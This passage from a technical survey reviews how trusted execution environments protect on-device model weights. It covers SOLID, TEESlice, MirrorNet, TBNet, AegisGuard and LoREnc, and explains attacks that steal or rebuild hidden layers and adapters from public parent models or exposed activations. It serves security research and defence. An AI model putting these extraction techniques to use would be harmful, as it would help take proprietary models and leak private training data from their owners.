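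To avoid running a full attack for each possible cut, SOLID fills the hidden layers with random weights and measures the model's loss on 1,500 samples before any retraining. A high loss suggests the attacker has a lot to rebuild. SOLID adds bottom layers to the hidden set until this loss reaches 95% of its value with the whole model randomised. For the four models ranging in size from Phi-1.5 to Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, the loss was strongly negatively correlated with the success of real attacks (−0.92 to −0.98). For OPT-350M the correlation was only about −0.33, and the method could not find the smallest safe set of layers.

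These results seem to contradict the image experiments, where hiding the first layers was one of the worst rules. The attacker's starting point probably explains much of the difference. Zhang and colleagues let the attacker replace the hidden layers with layers from the public parent model, while Huang and colleagues have the attacker start from random weights. Random weights are a fair assumption if the vendor trained its model from scratch and published nothing similar. But if the vendor fine-tuned an open model, the attacker can download the missing first layers in nearly their final form.

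The same choice makes the "everything hidden" column a weak baseline. It assumes an attacker who trains an entire language model from scratch on 51,000 examples, when a real thief would start from a capable open model and train it on the protected model's answers. Matching that column shows that the exposed layers are of little use to the attacker tested. In one version of the attack, the attacker sees the exact vectors that leave the hidden layers and trains the replacement to reproduce them, yet the copy of Llama2-70B reached only 22.4%. A better training method might recover much more, since this attacker has both the input and the output of just two hidden layers.

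SOLID's design also leaves the model open to harmful fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues mention that vendors hesitate to release weights partly because malicious users could remove a model's safety training. Under SOLID, a customer can't easily copy the model but can fine-tune nearly all of it, with results within 4% of what full access would give. Hiding the bottom layers therefore does little to stop a customer from retraining the model for a purpose the vendor wouldn't allow, as long as the customer keeps running it on the secure hardware.

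## Rebuilding the hidden part from public pretrained models

An attacker who can download the public parent model can initialize the hidden layers with its weights instead of random ones. The parent has a layer in almost every position that the TEE hides, and that layer is usually close to the secret one. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used public weights to fill the gaps in five published schemes. On average, their attack came much closer to the white-box baseline than to the black-box one against all five. In later papers, such as *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, the attacker has the parent from the start.

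### The attack step by step

The attacker first identifies the public model that the protected one was built from. The sizes and order of the exposed layers reveal the architecture, and Zhou and colleagues assume that standard fingerprinting techniques will then identify the exact model. If a scheme leaves whole layers readable, the attacker could probably compare them with the same layers in a few popular public models.

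Next, the attacker copies the parent and overwrites its weights with the private ones the device exposes. Four of the five schemes are the early selection rules described in the previous section. Against Magnitude, for example, about 99% of the weights in the attacker's copy are private.

ShadowNet, the fifth scheme, runs the ReLU operations in the TEE and all the convolutions on the GPU, after disguising the convolution weights with a matrix transformation and reordering the filters. The attacker therefore has the extra step of undoing the disguise, using the public model as a guide. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights this way.

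Finally, the attacker trains the patched copy on labels from the protected model, within the usual budget of under 1% of the training set.

The advantage over a black-box attack is easy to write down. Fine-tuning turns the public weights into the private ones by adding a set of changes, Δ:

private weights = public weights + Δ

A black-box attacker starts from the public weights and lacks all of Δ, whereas someone attacking a split model lacks only the part of Δ that belongs to the hidden weights.

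In an invented example with two weights, the public values are (2, −1), the private values are (2.4, −1.1), and the input is (3, 1). The private model outputs 3×2.4 − 1.1 = 6.1. The public model outputs 5, off by 1.1. If the TEE hides only the second weight, the attacker combines the exposed 2.4 with the public −1 and gets 6.2, off by 0.1. An attacker with no public model might guess 0.8 for the second weight and get 8, off by 1.9.

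### Why a few labels are enough

Each step of training changes every weight in proportion to its effect on the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Nearly every weight in every layer has some effect on the loss, so unless the provider freezes part of the model, the private data changes all of it. Zhang and colleagues see this as the root cause of the problem. The provider trains the whole model first and divides it afterwards, by which time no cut between layers can separate private information from public. (Their own defence, TEESlice, reverses the order and trains a small private part on an unchanged public backbone.)

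Fine-tuning usually makes only small individual changes to a model's weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes an earlier attack based on the observation that fine-tuned weight vectors often point in nearly the same direction as their public counterparts. Using direction alone, Zhou and colleagues matched scrambled weight columns of a fine-tuned language model to those of the pretrained model it came from, with 100% accuracy in three runs on one model.

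The private weights are close to the public ones, but the public model still doesn't perform the private model's task, because small changes add up when training coordinates them. For example, if an output depends on 768 inputs, each equal to 1, adding 0.01 to each weight moves the output by 7.68. A black-box attacker has to discover millions of such changes from a few hundred labels, while someone attacking a split model can read most of them from the device.

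The attacker often has to train the last layer from scratch, because a parent trained on other categories has no weights for the new ones. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this layer has 512 × 100 = 51,200 weights, not counting a constant for each category, and the attacker has fewer than 500 labels. The attack in the earlier example still reached 70.11% accuracy, probably because the exposed layers already group pictures by category, so the new layer only has to learn which category each group represents.

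### Five schemes under attack

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 15 designs for splitting a model between a TEE and a GPU. They excluded five that didn't fit the problem, including three that could not stop model theft and one that lost too much accuracy. They sorted the other ten into five categories and tested one design from each at the settings its designers used or recommended.

The tests covered five image classifiers (AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19) on four datasets. The published paper's main results cover three of the models, or 12 cases. *TEESlice* (2024), a longer version of the study, reports all 20. In the table, ratios are relative to the black-box baseline, and the share of the gap is calculated from the average accuracies in the 12 cases.

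| Scheme | Stealing accuracy, 12 cases | Stealing accuracy, 20 cases | Share of gap regained, 12 cases | Membership inference, 12 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.28× | 4.57× | 100% | 1.39× |
| ShadowNet | 4.28× | 4.56× | 90% | 1.39× |
| Serdab | 4.03× | 4.10× | 91% | 1.34× |
| DarkneTZ | 3.92× | 4.27× | 90% | 1.28× |
| Magnitude | 3.91× | 3.85× | 86% | 1.25× |
| SOTER | 3.76× | 4.20× | 82% | 1.16× |
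| Whole model in the TEE | 1.00× | 1.00× | 0% | 1.00× |

In the 12 cases, the white-box attacker averaged 84.2% accuracy and the black-box attacker 24.3%. Against the five schemes, the attacker's average accuracy ranged from 73.1% to 78.8%. It was lowest against SOTER, but SOTER also put the most layers in the TEE, and its lead disappeared when the other two models were included.

The published averages for ShadowNet, by which it appears to offer no protection, look too high. The individual results in the same tables average 3.98 for the 12 cases and about 4.39 for the 20. By these figures, ShadowNet offers a little protection, but not much for a scheme that disguises every convolution.

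A few individual results were much better for the defender. With AlexNet on STL10, SOTER held the attacker to 37.60% and ShadowNet to 35.98%, compared with 76.55% for the white-box attacker and 15.26% for the black-box attacker. *TEESlice* reports the strangest results, for ResNet34 protected by Magnitude. The attacker reached only 14.31% on CIFAR-10, against a black-box baseline of 12.07%, and 45.87% on UTKFace, slightly below the baseline of 46.16%.

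These low accuracies may not mean that the defences work. Magnitude used the same rule on the same ResNet34 for CIFAR-100, and the attacker reached 74.68%, within about six points of the white-box baseline. A patched model can be a bad starting point if the public weights don't work well with the private weights around them, and a short training run may not fix that. A determined attacker would notice the low accuracy and try other training settings or another way of filling in the hidden weights.

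### How much the weak baseline matters

The black-box attacker in these experiments looks weaker than it should be. On CIFAR-10, where random guessing scores 10%, it reached 24.38% accuracy with AlexNet, 14.62% with VGG16 and 10.90% with VGG19. The VGG models are much better classifiers than AlexNet, and the attacker started with pretrained versions of them, so one would expect the opposite order. The training settings may have suited some models poorly when labels were scarce.

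Zhou and colleagues' black-box attacker reached 68.44% on CIFAR-100 starting from ViT-Base, a public image model that is newer and stronger than ResNet18. Zhang and colleagues' black-box attacker had reached only 15.41% with ResNet18 and a similar budget of about 1% of the task data. Much of that difference may come from the better public model. This matters to a provider because a better public model lets an attacker achieve more without any exposed weights, which reduces the protection that even a perfect split can offer.

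A stronger baseline would shrink the ratios in the table and probably the shares of the gap too. It would not change the attacker's accuracy against the five schemes, which averaged only 5 to 11 points below the white-box figure.

### What the copy reveals about training data

Membership inference uses the substitute's confidence scores, so it works even though the protected apps return only labels. The black-box attacker did no better than random guessing (50%), so a ratio of 1.16 means the attacker classified about 58% of the records correctly, and 1.39 means nearly 70%. SOTER gave the best protection in seven of the 12 cases. With VGG16 on CIFAR-100, it let the attacker build a substitute with 66.06% accuracy, but membership inference scored only 50.10%. On the same task, the substitute built against DarkneTZ was slightly less accurate (63.68%), but membership inference scored 78.63%.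 A substitute can therefore copy a model's function well without revealing as much about its training data, so a provider who wants to protect both has to test for model theft and membership inference separately.

### Filling gaps in language models

The same idea works on transformers. Zhou and colleagues tested NNSplitter, which alters a small number of weights and keeps the corrections in the TEE, so the altered model is useless as it stands. An attacker who simply trained it on the available labels averaged 39.61% accuracy across ten combinations of model and task, compared with 62.51% for a black-box attacker starting from the public parent model.

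The attacker can repair the damage by comparing each exposed weight with the parent's. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the altered weights stand out from the usual differences in their row and column. The attacker replaces the suspicious weights with the parent's values and then trains as before. This repair raised average accuracy to 90.54%, compared with 91.11% for the white-box attacker. The largest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reached 96.48% at judging whether film reviews were positive, while the white-box attacker reached 96.68%.

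The altered entries were easy to find. In a harder test on BERT-Base, an older language model, Zhou and colleagues combined the sparse alterations with three other disguises. After removing the other three, their attack found 99.22% of the altered weights, and 99.36% of the weights it flagged were altered. NNSplitter and Magnitude both rely on the idea that losing a few important weights is enough to spoil the model. That may be true, but it does little to stop an attacker if the parent contains a good approximation of each missing weight.

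In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues also used prior knowledge to attack existing protections for language models. They report relative stealing accuracies of at least 3.37 against those protections and 0.94 against their own, which adds a dense mask to the weights. Zhou and colleagues have since broken LoRO's protection too.

### When there is no close parent

All these attacks assume that the attacker has the right parent model. If the provider trained the model from scratch and released nothing related to it, the attacker has to fill in the hidden layers some other way. Huang and colleagues' experiments with random replacements, described above, suggest that this matters a lot if the hidden layers are near the input, but much less if only the last layer is hidden.

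A merely similar public model could be nearly as useful as the parent or nearly useless, depending on where it came from. If two models were fine-tuned from the same parent, the weights at each position still correspond. This usually isn't true of models trained separately, even if they have the same architecture and behave alike, because the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary.

Suppose one network's first layer outputs (5, 1) and its second layer has weights (1, −2), so the result is 5 − 2 = 3. A second network has the same two units in the opposite order, so its first layer outputs (1, 5), its second layer has weights (−2, 1), and the result is again 3. If an attacker joins the first network's first layer to the second network's second layer, the result is 5×(−2) + 1×1 = −9 instead of 3. Real networks trained separately differ by more than the order of their units, so the attacker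 would need to align the layers first or retrain the borrowed layers heavily.

A provider who trains from scratch therefore has reason to be careful about what else it publishes. An earlier checkpoint or an open base version of the same model would have its units in the same order, and an attacker could use it as the parent.

Heavy fine-tuning should weaken the attack more gradually. As the hidden weights move further from the parent's, public replacements become less accurate, and at some point they may be no better than random ones. But the exposed weights move further too, so an attacker who copies them gets more of what the provider paid for. The attack's success depends most on how much the *hidden* part has changed, which fits with Sun and colleagues' decision to protect the tensors whose behaviour differs most from their public versions.

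The experiments cover only part of this range. Zhang and colleagues adapted general image classifiers to new categories, and Zhou and colleagues adapted their language models to tasks with at most 393,000 examples, far less data than is used to pretrain a language model. These results give little evidence about a model that a company has trained further on billions of words of its own text. A provider of such a model could run the first half of the attack itself, putting the parent's weights back into the hidden positions and measuring how much accuracy the patched model loses before and after a little training.

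## Training a small private part on a public backbone

A provider can keep private data out of the exposed layers by splitting the model before training it. The GPU then runs only a frozen public backbone, and all the weights trained on private data stay in the TEE.

The simplest version adds only a new last layer. A system called eNNclave does this, and when Zhang and colleagues tested it on their image classifiers, accuracy fell by an average of 34%. The frozen layers pick out features that suited the public model's original task, and a new last layer can only combine those features in new ways. To adapt the model properly, the private weights have to act on its middle layers too.

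### How TEESlice builds a model

After breaking the earlier schemes, Zhang and colleagues proposed TEESlice, which puts the private weights in small side connections called *slices*. A slice takes the output of one backbone layer, transforms it and feeds the result into a later layer, alongside the backbone's own output. Each slice is about 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it accompanies.

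Training starts with slices connecting every pair of backbone layers less than three steps apart, which is far more slices than the TEE could hold. The system multiplies each slice's output by a number α, which it trains together with the slice's weights. The loss penalises complexity as well as wrong answers, so α tends to shrink for slices that contribute little.

The system first deletes the slices whose α is below a cutoff of about 0.05, then prunes in rounds. At the start of each round it measures the model's accuracy and compares it with a threshold:

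threshold = (1 − δ) × accuracy of the ordinary, unsplit model

Zhang and colleagues set δ at 1%. If the model beats the threshold, the system saves it, deletes the few slices with the smallest α and retrains the rest. Otherwise it trains for another round without deleting anything. The last model it saved goes to the customer's device.

The earlier rules require a provider to simulate attacks to test how much each possible cut would reveal. This procedure does not, because every private weight goes into the TEE however much is pruned. The provider only has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller private part.

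### Masking activations and checking results

Data passing through the public backbone is not safe to expose, because an attacker who saw a slice's inputs and outputs could collect enough pairs to solve for the slice's weights. TEESlice therefore hides the activations from the GPU with the one-time pad described earlier. It also keeps the backbone's non-linear steps in the TEE, because ReLU does not work on masked numbers.

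The TEE rounds each activation to one of 256 levels before applying the pad with a prime *p*. The GPU multiplies the disguised activations by the public weights. The TEE already has the product of the pad's random numbers and the same weights, so it subtracts that product from the GPU's result and takes the remainder after dividing by *p*.

Suppose the activations are (2, 1), the weights are (3, −1), *p* is 11 and the random numbers are (9, 4). The sums are (11, 5), which reduce to (0, 5) modulo 11. The GPU receives (0, 5) and returns −5. The TEE has already computed 9×3 − 4 = 23. It subtracts 23 from −5 to get −28, whose remainder modulo 11 is 5, the correct answer. A real system needs a much larger prime, because the remainder only identifies the answer if *p* exceeds the range of possible answers.

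An attacker could also return slightly wrong results and watch how the TEE's output changes. TEESlice can catch this with a method known as Freivalds' algorithm. The TEE picks a secret random vector **s** and computes **Ws** in advance, where **W** is the weight matrix. For an input **h** and a returned output **y**, it checks that

**y** · **s** = **h** · (**Ws**)

The matrix from the first section, with columns (3, −1) and (0.5, −4), turns the input (2, 1) into the output (5, −3). If **s** is (1, 2), then **Ws** is (4, −9) and both sides equal −1. If the GPU returns (5, −2) instead, the left side becomes 1 and the TEE detects the error. For a layer of width 768, the check takes 1,536 multiplications per input, compared with 589,824 for the full product.

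Preparing a pad means multiplying its random numbers by the backbone's weights, which takes as much work as running the layer, and the TEE can never reuse a pad. *TEESlice*, the 2024 journal version of the study, gives two options: the TEE does this work while the device is idle, or the provider does it and sends the results. On a device in constant use, the TEE's total workload would therefore not fall much unless a server prepared the pads.

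### Accuracy and cost

Across four types of image classifier (leaving out AlexNet), the TEESlice versions lost an average of 0.34% of the original models' accuracy, but some losses were larger. The protected ResNet18 scored 76.79% on CIFAR-100, down from 79.94%, and the protected ResNet34 fell from 81.00% to 76.53%. Three of the four ResNet18 results are below the 1% threshold meant to stop the pruning, so Zhang and colleagues may have measured accuracy differently during training.

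AlexNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 56.46% to 61.96% because TEESlice in effect replaced it with a model built on ResNet18. All of the main experiments used ResNet18 as the backbone, whichever model the provider had started with.

In the original 12 cases, the slices accounted for an average of 4.95% of the computation. The earlier selection rules needed between 82% and 95% to stop model stealing, or 17 to 19 times as much. Zhang and colleagues' claim that TEESlice needs to protect less than a tenth as much computation is therefore fair for model stealing. It overstates the difference for membership inference, which DarkneTZ's rule of hiding the last layers could stop with 16.51%.

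The percentages also depend on which model TEESlice replaced. On CIFAR-10 the share was 3.80% for ResNet18, 1.83% for ResNet34 and 0.34% for VGG16, though the TEE used the same 41.64 MB of memory for both ResNets. The slices were probably about the same size each time, and the share fell because the original model was larger.

On a desktop computer with SGX, TEESlice ran 18.37 times as fast on average as the original model inside the TEE. The speed-up for VGG16 was 46.9 times, but this partly reflects a change of architecture, since ResNet18 runs about five times as fast as VGG16 even when both are entirely inside the TEE. The ResNet18 results are a better guide because the backbone matches the original model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, the computer processed 7.67 images per second with the whole model in the TEE, 46.63 with TEESlice and 288.56 with no protection.

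The slices took about 40% of the running time, despite being a small share of the computation. Moving data took another 36% and the non-linear steps 21%, leaving under 3% for the backbone on the GPU. Pruning the slices further would not reduce the time spent on data transfer and non-linear steps.

### Does it match hiding the whole model?

Zhang and colleagues say TEESlice gives black-box-level protection. The best argument for this is that, by design, the GPU receives public weights and numbers that look uniformly random, both of which an attacker could produce without the device. This is close to the simulation argument that would prove a split secure, although Zhang and colleagues do not present it as a formal proof. It depends on the TEE staying secure and on never reusing a pad, and it does not stop an attacker from learning where the slices attach.

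The attacker's accuracy averaged 1.23 times the black-box baseline in the 12 cases and 1.32 times in the 20 cases of the journal version. The table shows some of the individual results.

| Original model and dataset | Attack on TEESlice | Black-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 31.40% | 19.88% | 95.91% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 10.90% | 15.41% | 81.63% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 30.87% | 14.62% | 92.95% |
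| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 24.08% | 10.90% | 92.59% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 19.04% | 24.38% | 83.72% |

Across the 12 cases, the attacker averaged 29.1%, closing about 8% of the gap between the black-box and white-box baselines. Against the five earlier schemes, attackers closed between 82% and 91% of that gap.

Some of the 11.5-point gap between TEESlice and the baseline is probably noise. Zhang and colleagues also tested one attacker who knew only the backbone and another who knew only the original model's architecture. When the original was a ResNet18, both were apparently training the same public network, yet their results on CIFAR-10 differed by about eight points (25.63% and 17.33%).

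But noise should push the results down about as often as up, and the attacker beat the baseline in 15 of the 20 cases. The choice of starting model may explain this. Against TEESlice, the attacker trained a copy built on ResNet18. The black-box attacker used as the baseline started from the original architecture, and with VGG19 on CIFAR-10 it barely did better than guessing. A sensible black-box attacker would also have tried ResNet18, so the baseline was too weak. If the starting model does explain the excess, it comes more from this weak baseline than from any leak from the GPU.

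Membership inference scored exactly 50.00% against TEESlice in all 20 cases. That is the ideal result for a defence, but an attack that gave the same answer for every record would also score 50%. The black-box attack did no better, so the test could have missed a small leak.

### Extending the design to transformers

For transformers, *TEESlice* uses low-rank adapters as the slices. The importance numbers are hard to train in these models, so the system ranks the adapters by the sum of the absolute values of their weights and prunes those with the smallest sums first.

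Attention causes a bigger problem. A one-time pad works when the GPU multiplies activations by fixed weights, because the TEE can prepare the correction in advance. Attention multiplies two sets of activations, *x* and *y*. With pads *r* and *t*, the GPU would compute

(*x* + *r*)(*y* + *t*) = *xy* + *xt* + *ry* + *rt*

Only *rt* is known in advance. To recover *xy*, the TEE would have to compute *xt* and *ry* itself, and each takes as much work as the original product.

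The proposed solution replaces some attention layers with *linear attention*, which multiplies activations by weights instead. During training, each layer blends the two kinds in proportions set by a number β, and the loss pushes the blend towards linear attention. Layers that end up with a small β then switch completely to linear attention.

Substituting linear attention could undermine the principle behind TEESlice, because linear attention needs new weights and the pad hides only activations. If the provider trains those weights on private data and then runs them on the GPU, an attacker can read them, which is the exposure TEESlice was meant to eliminate. The provider would have to train the weights on public data or find a way to hide them.

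*TEESlice* calls the models in its main test of this extension large language models, but they are vision transformers, which classify images. The slices took 0.089% of the computation on average, and accuracy fell by 0.235%. The results do not include a stealing attack on these models or the number of attention layers that switched to the linear form.

A separate experiment attacked a language model, BART, on three classification tasks. The attacker averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, 56.05% in the black-box case and 81.46% with all the weights. On two of the tasks, both the TEESlice attacker and the black-box attacker scored about 50%, no better than chance. When the black-box attacker learns almost nothing, the test can rule out a large leak, but it can't show how TEESlice would fare against a capable attacker.

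Keeping every adapter in the TEE may also be too slow for large models, since *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports excessive delays from communication between the TEE and the rest of the device.

### An exposed branch and a secret branch

MirrorNet and TBNet each run two networks side by side, one exposed in the normal world and one secret in the TEE. Data passes only from the exposed network to the secret one, and the TEE returns only the final label, so secret activations never go back to the GPU.

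Because traffic flows only one way, the attacker can see what enters the secret branch but not what each of its layers produces, and so has no input-output pairs from which to solve for its weights. The TEE also needs no pads, since it sends no activations back. But the secret branch, unlike a slice, cannot correct the exposed branch's features as they develop.

In *MirrorNet* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the exposed branch has the same architecture as the provider's original model. The secret branch has matching layers with only one to four channels each, where an ordinary convolution might have dozens or hundreds. After each exposed layer, the TEE receives a few channels of the output, processes them and combines the result with what it has stored from earlier layers. At the end, the TEE adds the two branches' scores for each category and returns the category with the highest total.

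MirrorNet's exposed branch is meant to perform badly without its partner. Starting it from a public model would have made it too capable by itself, so MirrorNet trains both branches together from random weights. The exposed weights therefore learn from the private data, which the literature review in *TEESlice* notes as a weakness.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *TBNet*, object that MirrorNet also exposes the original architecture, which may itself be valuable. TBNet starts with two branches that have the same architecture, and the exposed branch holds the original model's weights. It trains the branches together so that some of what the model has learned moves into the secret branch. It then prunes the least important 10% of the channels from both branches, retrains, and repeats until accuracy drops too far. Finally, it restores the exposed branch to its state before the last round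 of pruning, so that the two architectures differ.

Even after this last step, an attacker who knows how the scheme works, as is usually assumed, can see from the exposed branch what the secret branch looked like one round earlier. The attacker would not know which channels were then removed, but would have a good idea of the secret branch's size and general layout.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for an attacker who copies the exposed branch and uses it as is. The MirrorNet results are for four secret channels.

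| Design | Original model | Both branches | Exposed branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorNet | VGG-7 | 91.9% | 73.3% |
| MirrorNet | VGG-16 | 94.7% | 86.1% |
| TBNet | VGG18 | 90.72% | 69.80% |
| TBNet | ResNet20 | 91.68% | 10.00% |

MirrorNet protects larger models less well. With only one secret channel, the exposed VGG-16 branch reached 94.3% accuracy, almost matching the full system. The tiny secret branch adds only 0.99% to VGG-7's running time on a Raspberry Pi, but it leaves most of the model's ability outside the TEE.

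TBNet makes nearly the opposite trade-off. Its secret branch for VGG18 reached 87.57% accuracy when Liu and colleagues retrained it without the exposed branch, so most of the model's ability is inside the TEE, along with much of the computation. Compared with running the whole model in the TEE, TBNet cut the TEE's memory use by a factor of up to 2.45 but was at most 1.22 times as fast.

The MirrorNet paper itself shows that direct copying is a weak attack. To criticise earlier schemes, Liu and colleagues replaced the last layer of a small classifier with random weights and restored the original accuracy using 1% of the training data. They did not try similar retraining on MirrorNet's exposed branch. They argue that an attacker would have to start from scratch because the secret branch is involved at every layer, but that seems doubtful when the exposed branch already classifies 86% of images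 correctly.

In the TBNet experiments, an attacker who retrained the exposed VGG18 branch on all of CIFAR-100's training data raised its accuracy from 42.64% to 65.59%, compared with 68.37% for the full system. Someone with that much data could train a good model without stealing anything, so it is hard to tell from this result how much the exposed weights helped. To measure that, Liu and colleagues would have needed to compare this attacker with a black-box attacker who had the same data, which they did not do.

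Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe a related system, FakeNN, that deliberately limits how well the exposed network can learn. This limit addresses retraining more directly, though an attacker could still move the exposed weights into a network without it.

### What the provider has to accept

According to *Amulet*, running a small part of a model in the TEE and a large part on the GPU has a serious practical drawback, because it requires a carefully designed architecture and extra training. To convert a finished model, a provider needs the private training data again and enough computing power to train a new model, since choosing which layers to move is not enough. Zhang and colleagues kept TEESlice's training time equal to that of the original models, so converting a finished model roughly doubles the total training time. A provider that plans for the split from the beginning needs much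 less extra training.

The backbone also has to suit the task. All four image datasets in the main experiments contain ordinary photographs, for which good public models are easy to find. Models for medical scans or unusual industrial sensors might need larger slices, or lose more accuracy, because the frozen layers would pick out less useful features. A stronger backbone would help, but it would also strengthen the black-box attack.

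A model trained privately from scratch has no public part to expose. Its owner could build slices on someone else's open model, which only makes sense if that model is nearly as good. The owner could also publish part of its own model as the backbone, but that would give away weights it paid to train. TEESlice protects what a company adds to a public model, so it is most useful to companies whose valuable work is in the fine-tuning.

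## Keeping fine-tuned adapters secret

A language model fine-tuned with an adapter is already divided the way TEESlice requires, so the provider can put the adapter in the TEE without designing a new architecture.

### How an adapter works

The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. An ordinary layer turns its input *x* into *xW*. LoRA adds a second path through two thin matrices, *A* and *B*:

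output = *xW* + (*xA*)*B*

If *W* is a *d* × *d* matrix, *A* is *d* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *d*, where *r*, called the *rank*, is usually small, such as 4 or 8. Training changes only *A* and *B*. Because *B* starts at zero, the adapter has no effect until training begins, as Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *VeilTune*.

The matrix in the first section, with columns (3, −1) and (0.5, −4), turned the input (2, 1) into (5, −3). Suppose a rank-1 adapter has the column (1, 2) as *A* and the row (0.5, −1) as *B*. Then *xA* is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4, and multiplying by *B* gives (2, −4). Adding this to (5, −3) changes the layer's output to (7, −7).

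The adapter saves nothing in this tiny example because *A* and *B* together hold four numbers, as many as *W*. But a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* at rank 8 hold 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The number of multiplications falls in the same proportion if the TEE computes *xA* first, since multiplying *A* by *B* first would produce another full-size matrix.

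A language model with 32 layers of this width and adapters on two matrices per layer has about 4.2 million private weights, which take 8.4 MB at 16 bits each. *AttestLLM* (2025) puts Arm TrustZone's secure memory at 10–32 MB, so the adapters fit, although the TEE also needs room for activations.

### A crossing at every layer

Each adapted layer needs the adapter's output before the model can continue, so data has to enter and leave the TEE at every layer. For a 1,000-token prompt, the inputs to one layer take about 8 MB at 16 bits. Across all 32 layers, the TEE has to receive about 262 MB of inputs to apply 8.4 MB of secret adapter weights.

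The TEE also can't return its results in the clear. The attacker knows *W*, so if they see a layer's input *x* and its output, they can subtract *xW* from the output to get the adapter's contribution. With about 4,096 sufficiently varied inputs, roughly one long document, they could then solve for the product *AB* using ordinary algebra.

An attacker who only wants a working copy needs much less. Xie and colleagues studied joint training, where one company owns the adapter and another supplies the data and sees some intermediate results. The adapter had rank 4 and sat in the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large, an older language model. The data owner trained its own adapter to reproduce the outputs of the adapted layers for a single batch of 32 texts. On film reviews, the copy agreed with the original on 99.2% of test inputs.

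For comparison, a model that the data owner trained on its own few examples already agreed with the original 90.6% of the time. The leak is clearer on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the copy reached 93.0%, against 72.4% for the data owner's own model.

A split therefore has to hide the activations too, as TEESlice does. LoRATEE, a 2025 system, also masks what crosses the boundary, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. It keeps the adapters and non-linear steps in the TEE and runs the backbone's matrix products on a GPU. To save time and memory, it loads adapters before they are needed and lets similar ones share parts. Its tests used a simulated SGX enclave, so they are weak evidence of its speed on real hardware.

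A server with a large enough TEE can run the public backbone inside it alongside the adapter, which avoids passing data between them across the TEE boundary. *Bilateral Protection* does this with Intel TDX. The adapter stays encrypted in storage until its owner has verified the software by remote attestation and released the key. The complete service took 0.94% longer than plain inference, but both ran on the CPU inside the same TEE, so the figure leaves out the slowdown from isolation and from running without a GPU.

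### Shielding only some adapters

AegisGuard, by Wang and colleagues, keeps in the TEE only the adapters that would help a thief most and runs the rest on the GPU. During fine-tuning, it ranks the adapters by their effect on model stealing. It does this by adding random noise to the model and using reinforcement learning, a method that tries different choices and favours those that score well. The noise presumably imitates an attacker who has only an imprecise version of an adapter, and an adapter is worth hiding if that imprecision ruins the stolen copy.

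AegisGuard then shrinks the shielded adapters with *structured pruning*, which removes whole rows or columns instead of scattered weights. This can reduce traffic as well as memory. If the system deletes a row of *A*, for example, the TEE no longer needs the matching entry of *x*, so pruning half of the rows would halve the input that crosses the boundary at that layer.

AegisGuard ran two to three times as fast as earlier ways of splitting a model and used a quarter of the TEE memory. The attacker's substitute model reached about 39% accuracy, the same as when the TEE shielded the whole model.

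There are two reasons to be cautious about AegisGuard. The adapters it leaves on the GPU contain weights trained on private data, so it loses the clean separation between public and private weights that made adapters attractive, and again depends on an estimate of which private weights are safe to expose. That estimate, like TensorShield's, is based on one particular kind of attack.

Activations could also expose the adapters. A GPU needs usable activations to run several layers without stopping, and one-time pads stop working at the non-linear steps. If AegisGuard leaves the activations readable between shielded adapters, an attacker can see each adapter's inputs and outputs, which is the information needed to copy it.

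### Moving part of the backbone into the adapter

Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, use the adapter to protect the backbone as well. Their method needs no secure GPU, no training data and no retraining. It relies on *singular value decomposition*, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 components in order of size. The provider prepares each layer in three steps:

1. It removes the largest components of *W*, usually four, and ships what is left. If *L* is the sum of the removed components, the device receives *W* − *L*.
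2. It adds *L* to the adapter, which gives *AB* + *L*.
3. It decomposes that sum again. The four largest components become a key, *K*, for the TEE. The remainder, *E*, becomes the adapter file on the device.

An authorised device adds everything together and gets the original fine-tuned layer:

(*W* − *L*) + *E* + *K* = *W* + *AB*

For example, suppose *W* has 10 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the adapter adds 1 to the 2. Removing the largest component of *W* leaves 0 and 2 on the diagonal. The adapter plus the removed component has 10 and 1 on its diagonal, so the 10 goes in the key and the 1 stays in the adapter file. For the input (1, 1), the authorised device computes (10, 3). Without the key, the output is (0, 3).

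Without the key, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which makes images from text, produced shapeless pictures. Its CLIP score, a measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. GPT-2 without the key repeated the same few characters. With the key, five Stable Diffusion adapters worked as before. Sana-0.6B, a compact image model, degraded less without the key. Its images of dogs and aeroplanes remained recognisable until Ahn and colleagues removed 16 components per layer.

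They tried two recovery attacks. In the first, the attacker fine-tunes the damaged Stable Diffusion model on ordinary captioned images. The table shows the CLIP score after one pass through the data, along with the slowdown on a phone, which was measured on one block of the network.

| Components removed | Before the attack | 1,000 images | 10,000 images | 100,000 images | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
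| 1 | 0.125 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.22% |
| 4 | 0.118 | 0.159 | 0.211 | 0.231 | 0.22% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.147 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 19.0% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 28.1% |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that LoREnc prevents meaningful recovery, but with four components removed, their usual setting, the attacker with 100,000 images regained about 76% of the lost score, and the score was still rising with more data. Removing 64 components protects better but causes a noticeable slowdown.

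The second attack, Spectral DeTuning, compares several fine-tuned versions of a model to recover the weights they shared before fine-tuning. It failed against LoREnc, probably because every version lacks nearly the same *L*, so comparing them can't reveal it.

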